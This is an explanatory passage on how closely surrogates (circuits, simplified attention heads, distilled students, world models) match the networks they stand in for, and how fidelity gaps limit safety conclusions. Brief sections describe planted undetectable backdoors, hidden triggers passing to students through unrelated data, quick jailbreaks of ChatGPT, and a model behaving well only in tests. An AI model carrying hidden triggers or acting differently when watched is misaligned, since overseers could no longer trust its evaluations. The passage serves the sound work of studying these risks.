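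Suppose a network computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1), and we take the first unit as the circuit, with a tolerance of 0.1. If we replace the second unit with zero, the circuit matches the network on the inputs 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. But if the input region runs from 0 to 1.3, the outputs differ by 0.3 at the upper end, so the circuit is not input-robust. It is also not patching-robust, because with x fixed at 0.5, patching can set the second unit to any value from 0 to 0.3, which can raise the output from 0.5 to 0.8.

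To check input robustness, Hadad and colleagues pair the circuit with the full network, much as Xiang and Shao paired a compressed copy with its original. To check patching robustness, the full network is run on a separate input, and its values are used for the parts removed from the circuit. This resembles a pessimal ablation, but it allows only values that the network can produce in the region.

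### When is a circuit as small as possible?

The whole network is trivially a perfect circuit for itself, so researchers look for small ones. "Smallest" can mean several things, which Hadad and colleagues illustrate with a toy network of six parts. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1. The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. The parts compute

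v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = 0,

and the network combines all six with ⊕. Everything except v₁ cancels, so the output is x₂.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its parts breaks the circuit | v₁ to v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or group of parts breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
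| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer parts | v₁ |

In the third example, v₂ and v₄ form a small circuit that produces the right output and needs both parts to do so. Someone who found this circuit might wrongly conclude that the network needs x₁ to calculate x₂.

The simplest search starts with the whole network and removes one part at a time, keeping each removal if the circuit still passes the check. This can get stuck at a circuit like v₁, v₂, v₃, where removing any single part fails the check but removing two together would pass. Hadad and colleagues prove that the search always reaches a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts back to a working circuit can never break it. They also prove that this condition holds when a circuit must have both guarantees, provided the patching region includes the input region and the removed parts can take values from different inputs at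 the same time.

Finding the smallest circuit is harder. The method looks for *blocking sets*, groups of parts from which every working circuit must include at least one. If one blocking set contains A and B and another contains only C, every working circuit must include C and at least one of A and B, so it has at least two parts. In the experiments, some circuits matched the lower limit found this way, which proves that they were as small as possible.

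### How often sampled circuits failed

Hadad and colleagues tested image networks for four tasks, using α,β-CROWN as the verifier. The parts were single neurons in the digit network, and in the others they were convolutional filters, which detect small visual patterns. For each task, the researchers ran the same search on 100 batches of images, once checking samples and once using the verifier. They then checked the circuits found using samples over the full region.

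| Task | Sampled circuits that failed on inputs | Failed on patching (found with zeros) | Failed on patching (found with averages) | Average parts in the input tests, sampled and verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 53.5% | 53.6% | 66.7% | 16.5 and 19.2 |
| Handwritten digits | 80.8% | 42.0% | 44.3% | 12.6 and 15.8 |
| Traffic signs | 72.4% | 62.0% | 59.5% | 28.9 and 29.6 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 90.5% | 42.9% | 36.7% | 5.8 and 6.8 |

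All the circuits found with the verifier passed, by design. In the input tests, they were only slightly larger than the sampled circuits, so the sampled circuits had often left out just a few parts that mattered. One likely reason the sampled circuits failed so often is that the search keeps removing parts until the circuit barely stays within the tolerance on the sampled images. A small change to an image can then push the circuit outside the tolerance.

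The verified circuits took far longer to find. The input tests took 3 to 50 minutes per circuit, compared with less than half a second for sampling, and the patching tests took up to 90 minutes.

This is progress on the fidelity gap, because the verifier proves a limit on the difference between circuit and network instead of estimating it from examples. An analyst can use the margin rule to transfer a conclusion from the circuit to the network. But the limit applies only to small changes around the chosen images, and a circuit that matches the network there may not match it on other images. The verifier also has to analyse the full network alongside the circuit, so the method doesn't work for networks too large to verify directly. Proving that certain filters are sufficient also doesn't explain what they do.

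For language models, the closest results concern single attention heads. Zhang and colleagues studied two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small that earlier researchers had identified as detecting repeated words. They tried to prove that the token each head attends to most would stay the same under tiny changes to the token vectors, less than 2% of the distance to the nearest other token. They succeeded on all 60 test sentences for one head but on only one sentence for the other, even though both heads had the same label. The second head may still be stable in some of the remaining cases, because a proof can also fail when the bounds are too loose.

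## When does agreement on test inputs fail on other inputs?

Hadad and colleagues could prove how closely a circuit matches its network throughout a region of inputs. For larger networks, researchers usually measure only how often the surrogate and the network agree on test inputs, which tend to resemble the inputs used to build the surrogate. The surrogate may match the network much less closely on unfamiliar inputs, which are often the ones an analyst cares about.

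### Brackets in new arrangements

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences of balanced brackets, such as ([]){}, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. Each transformer had two layers with one attention head per layer, and had to predict closing brackets whose partners were at least 10 positions back.

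The transformers seem to have learned roughly the method a programmer might write. The first layer computes the nesting depth at each position, which is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. The second layer finds the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. After "([]", for example, the depth is 1. The most recent opening bracket at depth 1 is "(", so the matching closing bracket is ")".

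To decide where to look, an attention head compares a vector for the current position, called the query, with a vector for each earlier position, called a key. The better they match, the more attention that position gets. Friedman and colleagues simplified this step in the second layer in three ways:

- **Projection.** They used 1,000 training sequences to find the directions in which the queries and keys vary most, then discarded everything outside the top few.
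- **Clustering.** They sorted the queries and keys from those sequences into groups and replaced each vector with the centre of the nearest group.
- **One-position attention.** They left the vectors alone but gave all the attention to the best-matching position. This method doesn't depend on any data.

They then compared each simplified transformer with the original on new sequences:

| Test sequences | Original's accuracy | Projection and clustering | One-position attention |
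|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar patterns of opening and closing, with different bracket types | Perfect | Close match | Close match |
| New patterns | Nearly perfect | Clearly worse match | Close match |
| Deeper nesting, up to 20 | About 75% | Clearly worse match | Slightly more accurate than the original |

The projected version, which kept only four of the 32 dimensions, made nearly identical predictions to the original on familiar patterns. On new patterns, it often failed while the original still succeeded. An analyst who tested only familiar patterns might therefore wrongly conclude that those four dimensions explain the attention head.

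The simplified vectors still recorded whether a depth was odd or even, but recorded the exact depth less precisely. The simplified transformers therefore tended to attend to a bracket an even number of positions away from the correct one. An eight-dimensional version did badly at depths 11 and 12, which the original handled well.

One-position attention erred in the other direction. In deeply nested sequences, the original sometimes gave the correct bracket the most attention but still made a wrong prediction because of the attention it gave to other brackets. Suppose it gives 40% to the correct "(" and 30% to each of two "[" brackets. The square brackets get 60% in total, so the original may predict "]". The simplified version puts all its attention on "(" and correctly predicts ")". Someone who relied on the simplified version would overestimate how well the original handles deep nesting.

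Unlike the merged networks described earlier, these simplifications have no guaranteed direction of error. A simplification that matches the original on several kinds of unfamiliar input may still fail on another.

### Predicting the next character of a program

Friedman and colleagues also trained four-layer transformers, with four attention heads per layer, to predict the next character in Java functions. They simplified one head at a time by projection and tested the result on Java, JavaScript, PHP and Go. In the main comparison they counted only characters that the original model predicted correctly, so every disagreement was a mistake introduced by the simplification.

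Agreement was consistently lower on the unfamiliar languages. The drop was larger for closing brackets and for words that had already appeared in the function than for spaces and Java keywords, perhaps because nearby text is often enough to predict spaces and keywords.

One head stood out when the researchers kept only 16 of its 64 dimensions: agreement on repeated words fell to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on unfamiliar languages. This head seems to be an *induction head*, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and helps the model copy what came next. The copying apparently relies on the discarded dimensions, and more so in languages the model hasn't seen.

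Agreement doesn't always fall on unfamiliar inputs. It was no lower on Java functions with deeper nesting than those in training. In another test, transformers translated instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands. The simplified versions matched their originals on new combinations with a familiar verb as well as they had on familiar inputs, and slightly less well on longer outputs.

### Why the gaps appear

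Projection and clustering depend on the data used to fit them, and a direction along which that data hardly varies may matter on other inputs. Suppose a network stores two numbers, u and v, and answers yes if u + 20v is positive. On familiar inputs, (u, v) is always (10, 1) or (−10, −1). Both points lie on one line, so projecting onto that line leaves them unchanged, and the network gives the same answers as before.

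For the new input (10, −1), the original computes 10 − 20 = −10 and outputs no. The simplified version projects the input to about (9.8, 0.98), computes 29.4 and outputs yes.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting the simplification to more varied data would help in some cases, but a simplification can still discard a weakly represented feature that the network needs. For example, if a network represents two features, u = ±10 and v = ±1, and all four combinations are equally common, u accounts for 99% of the variance. If the network's answer always follows the sign of v, a simplification that keeps only u is wrong half the time. In real networks, how strongly a feature is represented can depend on how common it was in training and how hard it is to compute, as well as on how useful it is.

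### Do larger models show the same problem?

The study used small models and simplified one part at a time. Friedman and colleagues point out that simplifying a whole circuit at once might produce larger gaps.

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested circuits in GPT-2 small and in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They scored each circuit by how well it preserved the full model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. A score of 1 means the circuit fully preserved the preference, and 0 means it did no better than a model with every part of the circuit disabled.

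They wrote several variants of each task, changing the wording, complexity or subject but not the rule for the right answer. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. In only 43 of the 136 pairs of variants did both circuits work on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one did, and in seven neither did.

One task lists objects in boxes ("The key is in box D, the rose is in box C") and asks what a particular box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found using questions about the first object scored 0.93 on such questions, but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. By contrast, all nine pairs transferred both ways on a task that involved continuing a repeated sequence.

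A circuit can also score highly by combining different mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found on addition scored −0.17 on the box task, and one found on the box task scored 0.12 on addition. But a circuit found on a mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. Its scores did not mean that the model handles both tasks in the same way.

Sparse autoencoders, which are related to transcoders, can have similar trouble. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that they fail on combinations of features withheld from their training, even though they were trained on the individual features.

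Separately trained models can be more consistent than this suggests. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models of different sizes on the same ten datasets to see whether small ones could predict how the choice of data affects a 760-million-parameter model. The errors of a 57-million-parameter model generally rose and fell with those of the large one. The smallest model, with 40 million parameters, matched the large one well on four test sets but less well on two sets of factual and reading questions. An analyst would still need to know which kind of test resembled the intended use.

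### Looking inside for a warning

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) created an extreme case of the problem and found a partial remedy. They trained 270 small transformers to judge sequences of round brackets. In the training data, every sequence either was properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A model could therefore get every training answer right by checking the nesting or by counting the two kinds of bracket.

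All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar sequences, so any two of them agreed on almost all of these. The researchers also tried sequences such as "())(", which has equal numbers of each bracket but isn't properly nested. Some models rejected these sequences, some accepted them, and others judged them by whether the first bracket was an opening one, a shortcut they did not use on familiar sequences.

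Attention patterns on familiar sequences helped predict which rule a model would follow on new ones. Models with a head that tracked nesting violations usually applied the nesting rule to the new sequences. But when the researchers disabled these heads to test their effect, they found that some had been working against that rule. A pattern inside a network can therefore help predict its behaviour without causing it.

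To find out which signs were useful, Li and colleagues needed many models that they could test on the new sequences. This is much harder with large language models, and *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes detecting failures on unfamiliar data as a significant challenge for current methods.

### Students that don't match their teachers

Unlike the simplifications described so far, distillation doesn't have to discard information, because the student can have the same architecture as the teacher. The student would then agree perfectly with the teacher if it had the same weights, but training often fails to find those weights or equivalent ones.

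Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues distilled image classifiers into networks of the same architecture in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021). On handwritten digits, with enough training examples, student and teacher agreed on over 99% of test images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they agreed on only about 77%. When the teacher was a group of five larger networks, the best of many training setups reached 86% agreement.

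Giving the student more capacity or more varied examples helped little. The main obstacle was that the student didn't match the teacher even on the images used for distillation. In one experiment, agreement on those images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. Agreement reached nearly 100% if the student's weights started more than a third of the way from random values to the teacher's final weights, but if they started a quarter of the way or less, the student settled on a different solution.

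Part of the measured agreement may not come from imitation. Any two classifiers that are each right on 95% of inputs must agree on at least 90% of them. Stanton and colleagues therefore also tested students distilled from a different teacher. These often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

Measuring a student's accuracy can't replace testing its fidelity, meaning how often it agrees with its teacher. Some students were more accurate than their teachers, which is possible only if the two disagree. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein et al., 2025) reviews several studies in which agreement was lower than expected and was not reliably related to accuracy. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak link between a student's performance and its agreement with the teacher when language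 models answered mathematical and commonsense questions.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that students can also acquire traits that their training data doesn't seem to contain. They called this *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe a typical experiment:

1. Tell a teacher model that it loves wolves, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
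2. Discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Train a student on the rest, without the instruction about wolves.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

In one version, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. Comparing the student and teacher on lists of numbers would not reveal this change, because it appears only when someone asks about animals. The change also depended on the surrounding text, and the share was only 12.9% when the researchers removed the standard instruction that had preceded every training example.

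Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. The instruction given to the teacher shifts the teacher's internal values in a fairly constant direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student with the same starting weights can imitate those numbers by learning a similar shift, which also affects what the student says about animals. When Blank and colleagues removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the trait almost stopped passing to the student. Different models represent concepts along different directions, which would explain why traits rarely pass from one model to another.

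Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Nief and colleagues trained most of their students through LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights to a frozen model. The effect was strongest for adapters of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find it in a 160-million-parameter model with all the weights trained. They also found transfer between different models, although it was usually much weaker:

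| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

(The controls were students trained on numbers from a teacher without the trait. The increase is in the probability of naming the animal.)

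In these small models, much of the signal lay in how often the teacher used each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn at random at the same frequencies, 40 to 92% of the transfer remained. In earlier experiments on larger chat models, similar changes removed most of the transfer, so the mechanism may differ between models.

*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students can become more likely to express related traits as well as the teacher's known trait, so testing only for the known trait may not be enough. An analyst who uses a distilled student as a surrogate therefore can't tell from the training data alone which of the teacher's traits the student shares.

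### Choosing the surrogate that looks best

A company that wants to hide a fault in its system could build many high-fidelity surrogates and publish the one that makes the system look best. Aïvodji and colleagues called this *fairwashing* in a 2019 paper of that name. Their program searched for short lists of if-then rules that imitate an unfair model while appearing fair. On real datasets, it found lists that matched the model closely but were considerably less unfair than it.

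Suppose a lender's model approves 300 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women. A surrogate makes the same decisions except that it approves 50 more women. It agrees with the model on 95% of the 1,000 applicants, but it approves 60% of each group, so it doesn't reproduce the model's ten-point gap. If only 100 of the 1,000 applicants belong to a minority, a surrogate with the same agreement can miss a gap of 50 points, because all 50 changed decisions could be in that group.

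Measuring agreement separately for each group would expose the first case, where agreement is 100% for men and 90% for women. But an auditor needs access to the original's decisions to do this, and has to know which groups to compare. An honest analyst could make the same mistake when several surrogates have similar fidelity and one gives a simpler or more welcome explanation.

### Behaviour too rare to find

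Fairwashing hides differences that appear in ordinary data, but other differences may appear only on inputs that nobody is likely to try. A targeted search found the fault in the email recogniser described earlier, but someone who plants a fault can make it far harder to find. If a network misbehaves on one input in a trillion, a million random tests have only about a one-in-a-million chance of including such an input.

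A cleverer search for inputs on which two models disagree may still find none. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can give it hidden behaviour that no feasible test of its inputs and outputs will detect.

A surrogate built from the original's answers to ordinary inputs would probably lack this behaviour, and could still agree with the original on every test. The surrogate could also inherit the behaviour, since *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which hidden triggers passed from a teacher model to a student model through unrelated data.

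A proof about an over-approximating surrogate would also cover such hidden behaviour, for every input in its range. But building the surrogate requires the original model's weights, and existing methods don't yet scale to current language models.

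## How should a fidelity gap change a conclusion about the original?

An analyst who has proved a claim about a surrogate still has to work out what follows for the original. That depends on the claim and on what the analyst knows about the fidelity gap. Often a weaker version of the claim holds for the original.

### Start from the kind of gap

The first step is to write down the claim and the inputs it covers, since two networks can match exactly on one range of inputs and differ outside it. The next is to decide what anyone has established about the gap on those inputs. There are five possibilities:

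- *No gap*: a proof shows that both systems give the same output for every allowed input, as with an unrolled network.
- *A one-sided gap*: a proof shows that the surrogate fails wherever the original does, and perhaps elsewhere too, as with merged networks.
- *A bounded gap*: a proof shows that the two outputs never differ by more than ε on any allowed input.
- *A sampled gap*: someone has run both systems on a sample of inputs and counted the disagreements.
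- *An unmeasured gap*: nobody has compared the two, or the comparison covered different inputs from those in the claim.

If several steps separate the surrogate from the system in use, each step can add its own gap, and the weakest step limits the conclusion. For example, an exact decision tree has no gap from the network it was derived from. But if that network runs on a graphics processor and nobody has bounded or tested the rounding errors, the gap between the tree and the running copy is unmeasured.

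The table shows how three claims about a surrogate carry over to the original. A "replay" means running the original on the input that made the surrogate fail.

| Gap | "It is always safe" | "It can fail" | "It fails with probability p" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| One-sided | Holds | Needs a replay | The original's probability is at most p |
| Bounded by ε | Holds if the surrogate is safe with ε to spare | Holds if the surrogate breaks the limit by more than ε; otherwise needs a replay | Holds within limits that depend on ε |
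| Sampled | Becomes "rarely fails", for similar inputs | Needs a replay | Holds give or take the rate of disagreement, for similar inputs |
| Unmeasured | Does not carry over | Needs a replay | Does not carry over |

The easiest claim to transfer from a surrogate is that the original can fail, because one run of the original can confirm it. Even a very inaccurate surrogate can suggest inputs to try, as the two-state automata did for the networks that recognised chains of contact.

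To illustrate the entry for probabilities under a bounded gap, suppose failure means an output above 2 and ε is 0.1. The original must fail wherever the surrogate's output is above 2.1, and it can fail only where the surrogate's output is above 1.9. If the surrogate's output is above 2.1 on 1% of inputs and above 1.9 on 4%, the original fails on between 1% and 4% of inputs.

The table omits two common claims, "it works by this mechanism" and "it lacks this mechanism". Neither carries over in any row, because the rows describe only outputs, not the steps behind them. An analyst has to classify the gap in internal behaviour separately. For instance, interchange interventions on the original give a sampled gap for a proposed mechanism. Good results support "it works by this mechanism" for similar inputs and interventions.

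Chlenski and colleagues argue that any measure of fidelity should be tied to a stated dataset and a stated claim. Even the closest pair among their eleven models, two 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama, had an r² of 0.96 for the answers but 0.83 for how much each sentence affected the answer.

The claim that the original model lacks a mechanism is harder to support because of the proxy fidelity problem. An analyst would need a proven limit on the effect of whatever the surrogate leaves unexplained. Compact proofs provide such limits for small networks, but nobody has one for a full-size language model.

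### Deriving a limit from a sample

For a sampled gap, the link between the two systems is a short inequality. Choose one distribution of inputs (a way of drawing them at random) and one definition of failure. If the original fails on an input, either the surrogate fails on it too or the two disagree. Therefore

P(original fails) ≤ P(surrogate fails) + P(the two disagree).

Swapping the two systems gives a lower limit: the original's failure probability is at least the surrogate's minus the probability that they disagree.

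If an analyst has proved that the surrogate never fails, the first term on the right is zero. But if the two disagree on 2.1% of inputs, the analyst can conclude only that the original fails on at most 2.1% of such inputs. (For a system that makes many decisions in a row, an "input" here has to be a whole run, because disagreements add up over the steps.)

The disagreement rate is itself an estimate. Suppose an analyst tries n independent inputs and finds no disagreement. If the true rate is d, the chance of this result is (1 − d)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of d at which that chance falls to 5%:

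(1 − d)ⁿ = 0.05, so d ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If the surrogate and the original agree on all 20,000 inputs, the 95% upper confidence limit on their disagreement rate is 3/20,000, or 0.015%. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million inputs with no disagreements. For n inputs, one disagreement raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. With no disagreements, requiring 99.9% confidence instead of 95% raises it to 6.9/n.

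This arithmetic holds only if the inputs are independent, which is hard to achieve with systems that run over time. Farooq and Iqbal tested their drone trees on 20,000 held-out decisions. Their training data contained 100 decisions per run, and at that rate the held-out decisions would come from about 200 runs. Decisions within a run can be very alike. In the extreme case, where the two systems agree or disagree throughout each run, the 20,000 decisions count as only 200 independent samples. A test that found no disagreements would then give a limit of 1.5% instead of 0.015%.

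An agreement rate measured on one network may not apply to another trained the same way. Farooq and Iqbal report a rate of 97.9% plus or minus 1.2 percentage points across five random seeds, so disagreement for a particular team of drones might easily be 1% or 3%.

### When is the surrogate worth including?

The analyst has to run the original to count disagreements, and could count its failures instead. If the surrogate never fails, every failure of the original is also a disagreement, so counting failures gives an upper limit at least as low. Suppose that 20,000 independent inputs produce 420 disagreements, none of which is a failure of the original. Direct testing then puts the original's failure rate below 0.015%, while the inequality only puts it below about 2.3%.

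The surrogate is more useful when failures take a long time to recognise. A doctor may need an hour to decide whether a diagnosis is wrong, but a program can compare two diagnoses instantly. If the surrogate's failure rate is already known, the analyst can test the original on many cases that no doctor has reviewed by comparing its diagnoses with the surrogate's.

A surrogate can also make an estimate of the original's failure rate more precise. Suppose a model checker calculates that the surrogate fails on exactly 5% of inputs, and the two systems disagree on about 0.1%. Estimating the original's failure rate from 10,000 direct tests would give a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. The analyst could instead use those tests to estimate the difference between the two failure rates, then add it to the known 5%. The margin of error falls to about 0.06 points, because the two systems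 rarely differ.

### When the inputs change

The inequality holds for one distribution at a time. Suppose some inputs are more common in use than they were in the sample, but none is more than k times as common. The inputs on which the two systems disagree can then have at most k times their old total probability, so

P(original fails in use) ≤ P(surrogate fails in use) + k · P(the two disagreed before).

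With k = 10, a limit of 0.015% on disagreement becomes 0.15%. At a disagreement rate of 2.1%, the bound is useless once k reaches 48, because its last term is then greater than 1.

The factor k grows quickly when an input has several parts. In the drone simulation, each drone starts on a random square of a 20 × 20 grid. If all five drones start in one 5 × 5 corner, each has 25 possible squares instead of 400, so each of those squares is 16 times as likely. If their starting squares are independent, k is 16⁵, or about a million. Even if only one run in a million contained a disagreement before, the bound would now guarantee nothing.

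Recalculating the trees' collision risk for the new starting positions would update only the first term of the inequality, so the analyst would still need to re-estimate the second.

Inputs can also change in response to the system. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. They write that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. (The 95% upper confidence limit is three per million. A car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of completing a million without failing.) But human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them, and the test miles would then no longer represent normal traffic.

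The bound gives no protection if an adversary picks the inputs, because the adversary needs only one input on which the original fails, however rare it was in the sample. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release.

A model that can distinguish tests from real use can cause the same problem without an outside attacker. If it behaves well only in tests, a surrogate that matches it perfectly there may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this possibility one of the hardest to rule out by testing.

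### When disagreements cluster in dangerous cases

Suppose one input in 200 is dangerous, meaning that a wrong decision on it could cause harm. A surrogate matches the original on all the other inputs but on only 60% of the dangerous ones, so its overall agreement is 99.8%. Even if an analyst proves that the surrogate handles every dangerous input correctly, the original could still fail on 40% of them.

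*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) similarly warns that accurate predictions alone do not establish safety in models that predict the consequences of actions, because errors can lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the system updates itself.

A rare situation can account for a small share of all disagreements and still have a high disagreement rate, which is what determines the risk. In the drone study, 68% of disagreements between the tree and the network arose when a drone had at least three others within communication range, and 7% arose when it was close to another drone. The two disagreed on 2.1% of all decisions, so disagreements at close range made up about 0.15% of all decisions. If drones came that close in 1% of decisions, the disagreement rate at close range would be about 15%. To calculate the real rate, an analyst would need to know how common close encounters are.

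Sampling the dangerous cases directly can help a lot, because a random sample may contain few of them. Suppose that only the dangerous inputs, 0.5% of the total, can lead to failure, and that the surrogate never fails. A random sample of 20,000 inputs includes about 100 dangerous ones. If the original and the surrogate agree on all of them, the limit on the original's failure rate among dangerous inputs is 3/100, or 3%.

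Suppose the analyst draws 15,000 inputs from the dangerous group alone and again finds no disagreement. The limit within the group is 0.02%. As a share of all inputs, the limit on dangerous disagreements is 0.5% × 0.02%, or one in a million. Establishing that limit by sampling at random from all inputs would have taken three million samples. The calculation is valid only if the analyst knows how common dangerous inputs are and has included every kind in the group, which isn't the case if there is a danger nobody thought of.

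### Searching for disagreements

An analyst can also search for disagreements. Deé-Lukács, Földvári and Pataricza do this in *Evaluation of Embedded AI Through Model Difference Analysis* for a network that predicts faults in the air supply unit of a metro train. They train a simple rule-based surrogate on the same data, aiming to catch as many real faults as possible. They then use an existing algorithm to fit a *joint surrogate tree* to both models. The models share a path through the tree until their behaviour diverges, where the path splits into separate branches. The tests along those branches describe the conditions under which the models disagree.

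Deé-Lukács and colleagues then compare both models with the true labels. They consider errors that the network makes and the surrogate doesn't the most dangerous in practice. Where only the surrogate is wrong, it is usually too simple, and a deeper tree may fix the problem. Where both are wrong, only the labels reveal the error. They also recommend weighing each kind of error by how much damage it could do, since a rare missed fault can matter more than many false alarms.

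Engineers can use the disagreements they find to improve the surrogate. They then need a fresh random sample to estimate the new disagreement rate, because they have fitted the surrogate to the old cases. They also cannot apply the 3/n rule when a targeted search finds no disagreements, because the rule assumes random inputs.

### Adding an error margin from data

*Conformal prediction* uses a sample of errors to put a margin around a surrogate's output. In its simplest form, it works like this:

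1. Set aside n calibration inputs that played no part in building the surrogate.
2. For each one, measure how far the surrogate's output is from the original's.
3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest. For 95% coverage, take the error at position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up, and call it q.
4. For each new input, report the surrogate's output plus or minus q.

With 99 calibration inputs, q is the 95th smallest error. If a new input comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions relative to the other 99, so it has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than q. This holds regardless of how the network works or what its errors look like. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) explains that an analyst can even start with a surrogate that has no error estimate and treat every prediction as perfect.

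The analyst can then use q much like ε in the margin rule, but the conclusion is weaker. If the surrogate stays below a limit by at least q on every input, the original stays below it on about 95% of inputs from the same distribution. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies the idea to a network that predicts where a robot with slightly random motion will be ten steps later. The calibrated margin links the network's predictions to the positions the robot can reach, at a chosen confidence level.

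The 95% is an average over many possible calibration sets, so coverage from one small set can be lower. With 99 inputs, about one set in 20 gives a q that covers fewer than 91% of new cases. More calibration data reduces this variation, but collecting it may be slow if each run of the original takes hours.

The calibration inputs also have to represent the inputs the surrogate will be used on, but they need not resemble its training data. *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Models using Conformal Prediction* (2024) reports valid margins for surrogates of physical systems even in conditions outside their training data. If the surrogate is less accurate in those conditions, calibrating on data from them widens the margin to match.

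### Comparing the two while the system runs

Engineers can keep comparing a surrogate with the original after deployment. Every real input then comes from the distribution that matters, so they don't need to guess k for the period already observed. Farooq and Iqbal recommend combining their check of the trees with monitoring during operation. The comparison can also trigger a response. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a monitor that compares incoming observations with a model's predictions and switches to a more cautious policy if they diverge.

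A system that falls back to the surrogate's action whenever it differs from the network's will always take the surrogate's action, so this amounts to deploying the surrogate. To benefit from the network, engineers have to let the system take the network's action in some of the cases where the two differ.

One way to do this is the *black-box simplex architecture*, which combines an advanced controller with a simpler, trusted one. The advanced controller may act as long as the trusted one could still bring the system back to safety afterwards. The check needs to look only a few steps ahead because the system repeats it as it runs, but it still needs a reliable model of those steps. A monitor that only waits for an unexpected observation offers less protection, since the first one may be the accident itself.

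### What counts as assurance?

Researchers disagree about whether a safety claim can rest on anything weaker than a sound relation. Dalrymple and colleagues argue for *guaranteed safe AI*, in which a verifier shows that a system meets a safety specification according to a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. Here, the world model is a surrogate and the original is part of the real world. Where feasible, they want the world model to over-approximate reality, so that a proof about the model would also hold for the world.

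"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a sound limit on the probability of failure and a proof short enough for people to check. Standardised tests are at level 2, and automated attacks that use a network's internal states are at level 5. The paper argues that strong guarantees need at least level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered.

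They object to testing mainly because it always assumes some similarity between the test inputs and the real ones. They compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but a deeper theoretical understanding later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that proving something about a model does not prove it about the world. Engineers verified the onboard software for the Perseverance rover's 2021 landing on Mars, but the proof did not cover the landing itself. According to figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%. Dickson would accept formal models as a source of rough estimates, but not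 as a guarantee against major AI threats.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality well enough. Showing this is the second of the two proofs that any over-approximation needs. A program can check that proof with simple arithmetic for merged networks, but nobody knows how to write one for a human body or an economy.

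*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model can be sound without being exact. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature itself. This is a good answer to the demand for perfect detail, but someone still has to establish that the limit is high enough for the temperature to stay below it, and for a physical system the evidence has to come partly from measurement.

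A footnote by Dalrymple and colleagues shows the same dependence. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For this lower bound to be 99% over 1,000 steps, ε has to be about 0.001%. If the only evidence for ε comes from observation, the 3/n rule requires about 300,000 independent steps without an error, under the same conditions as in use. The claim about real-world safety then depends on an estimate of ε from a sample, even if the proof about the model is flawless.

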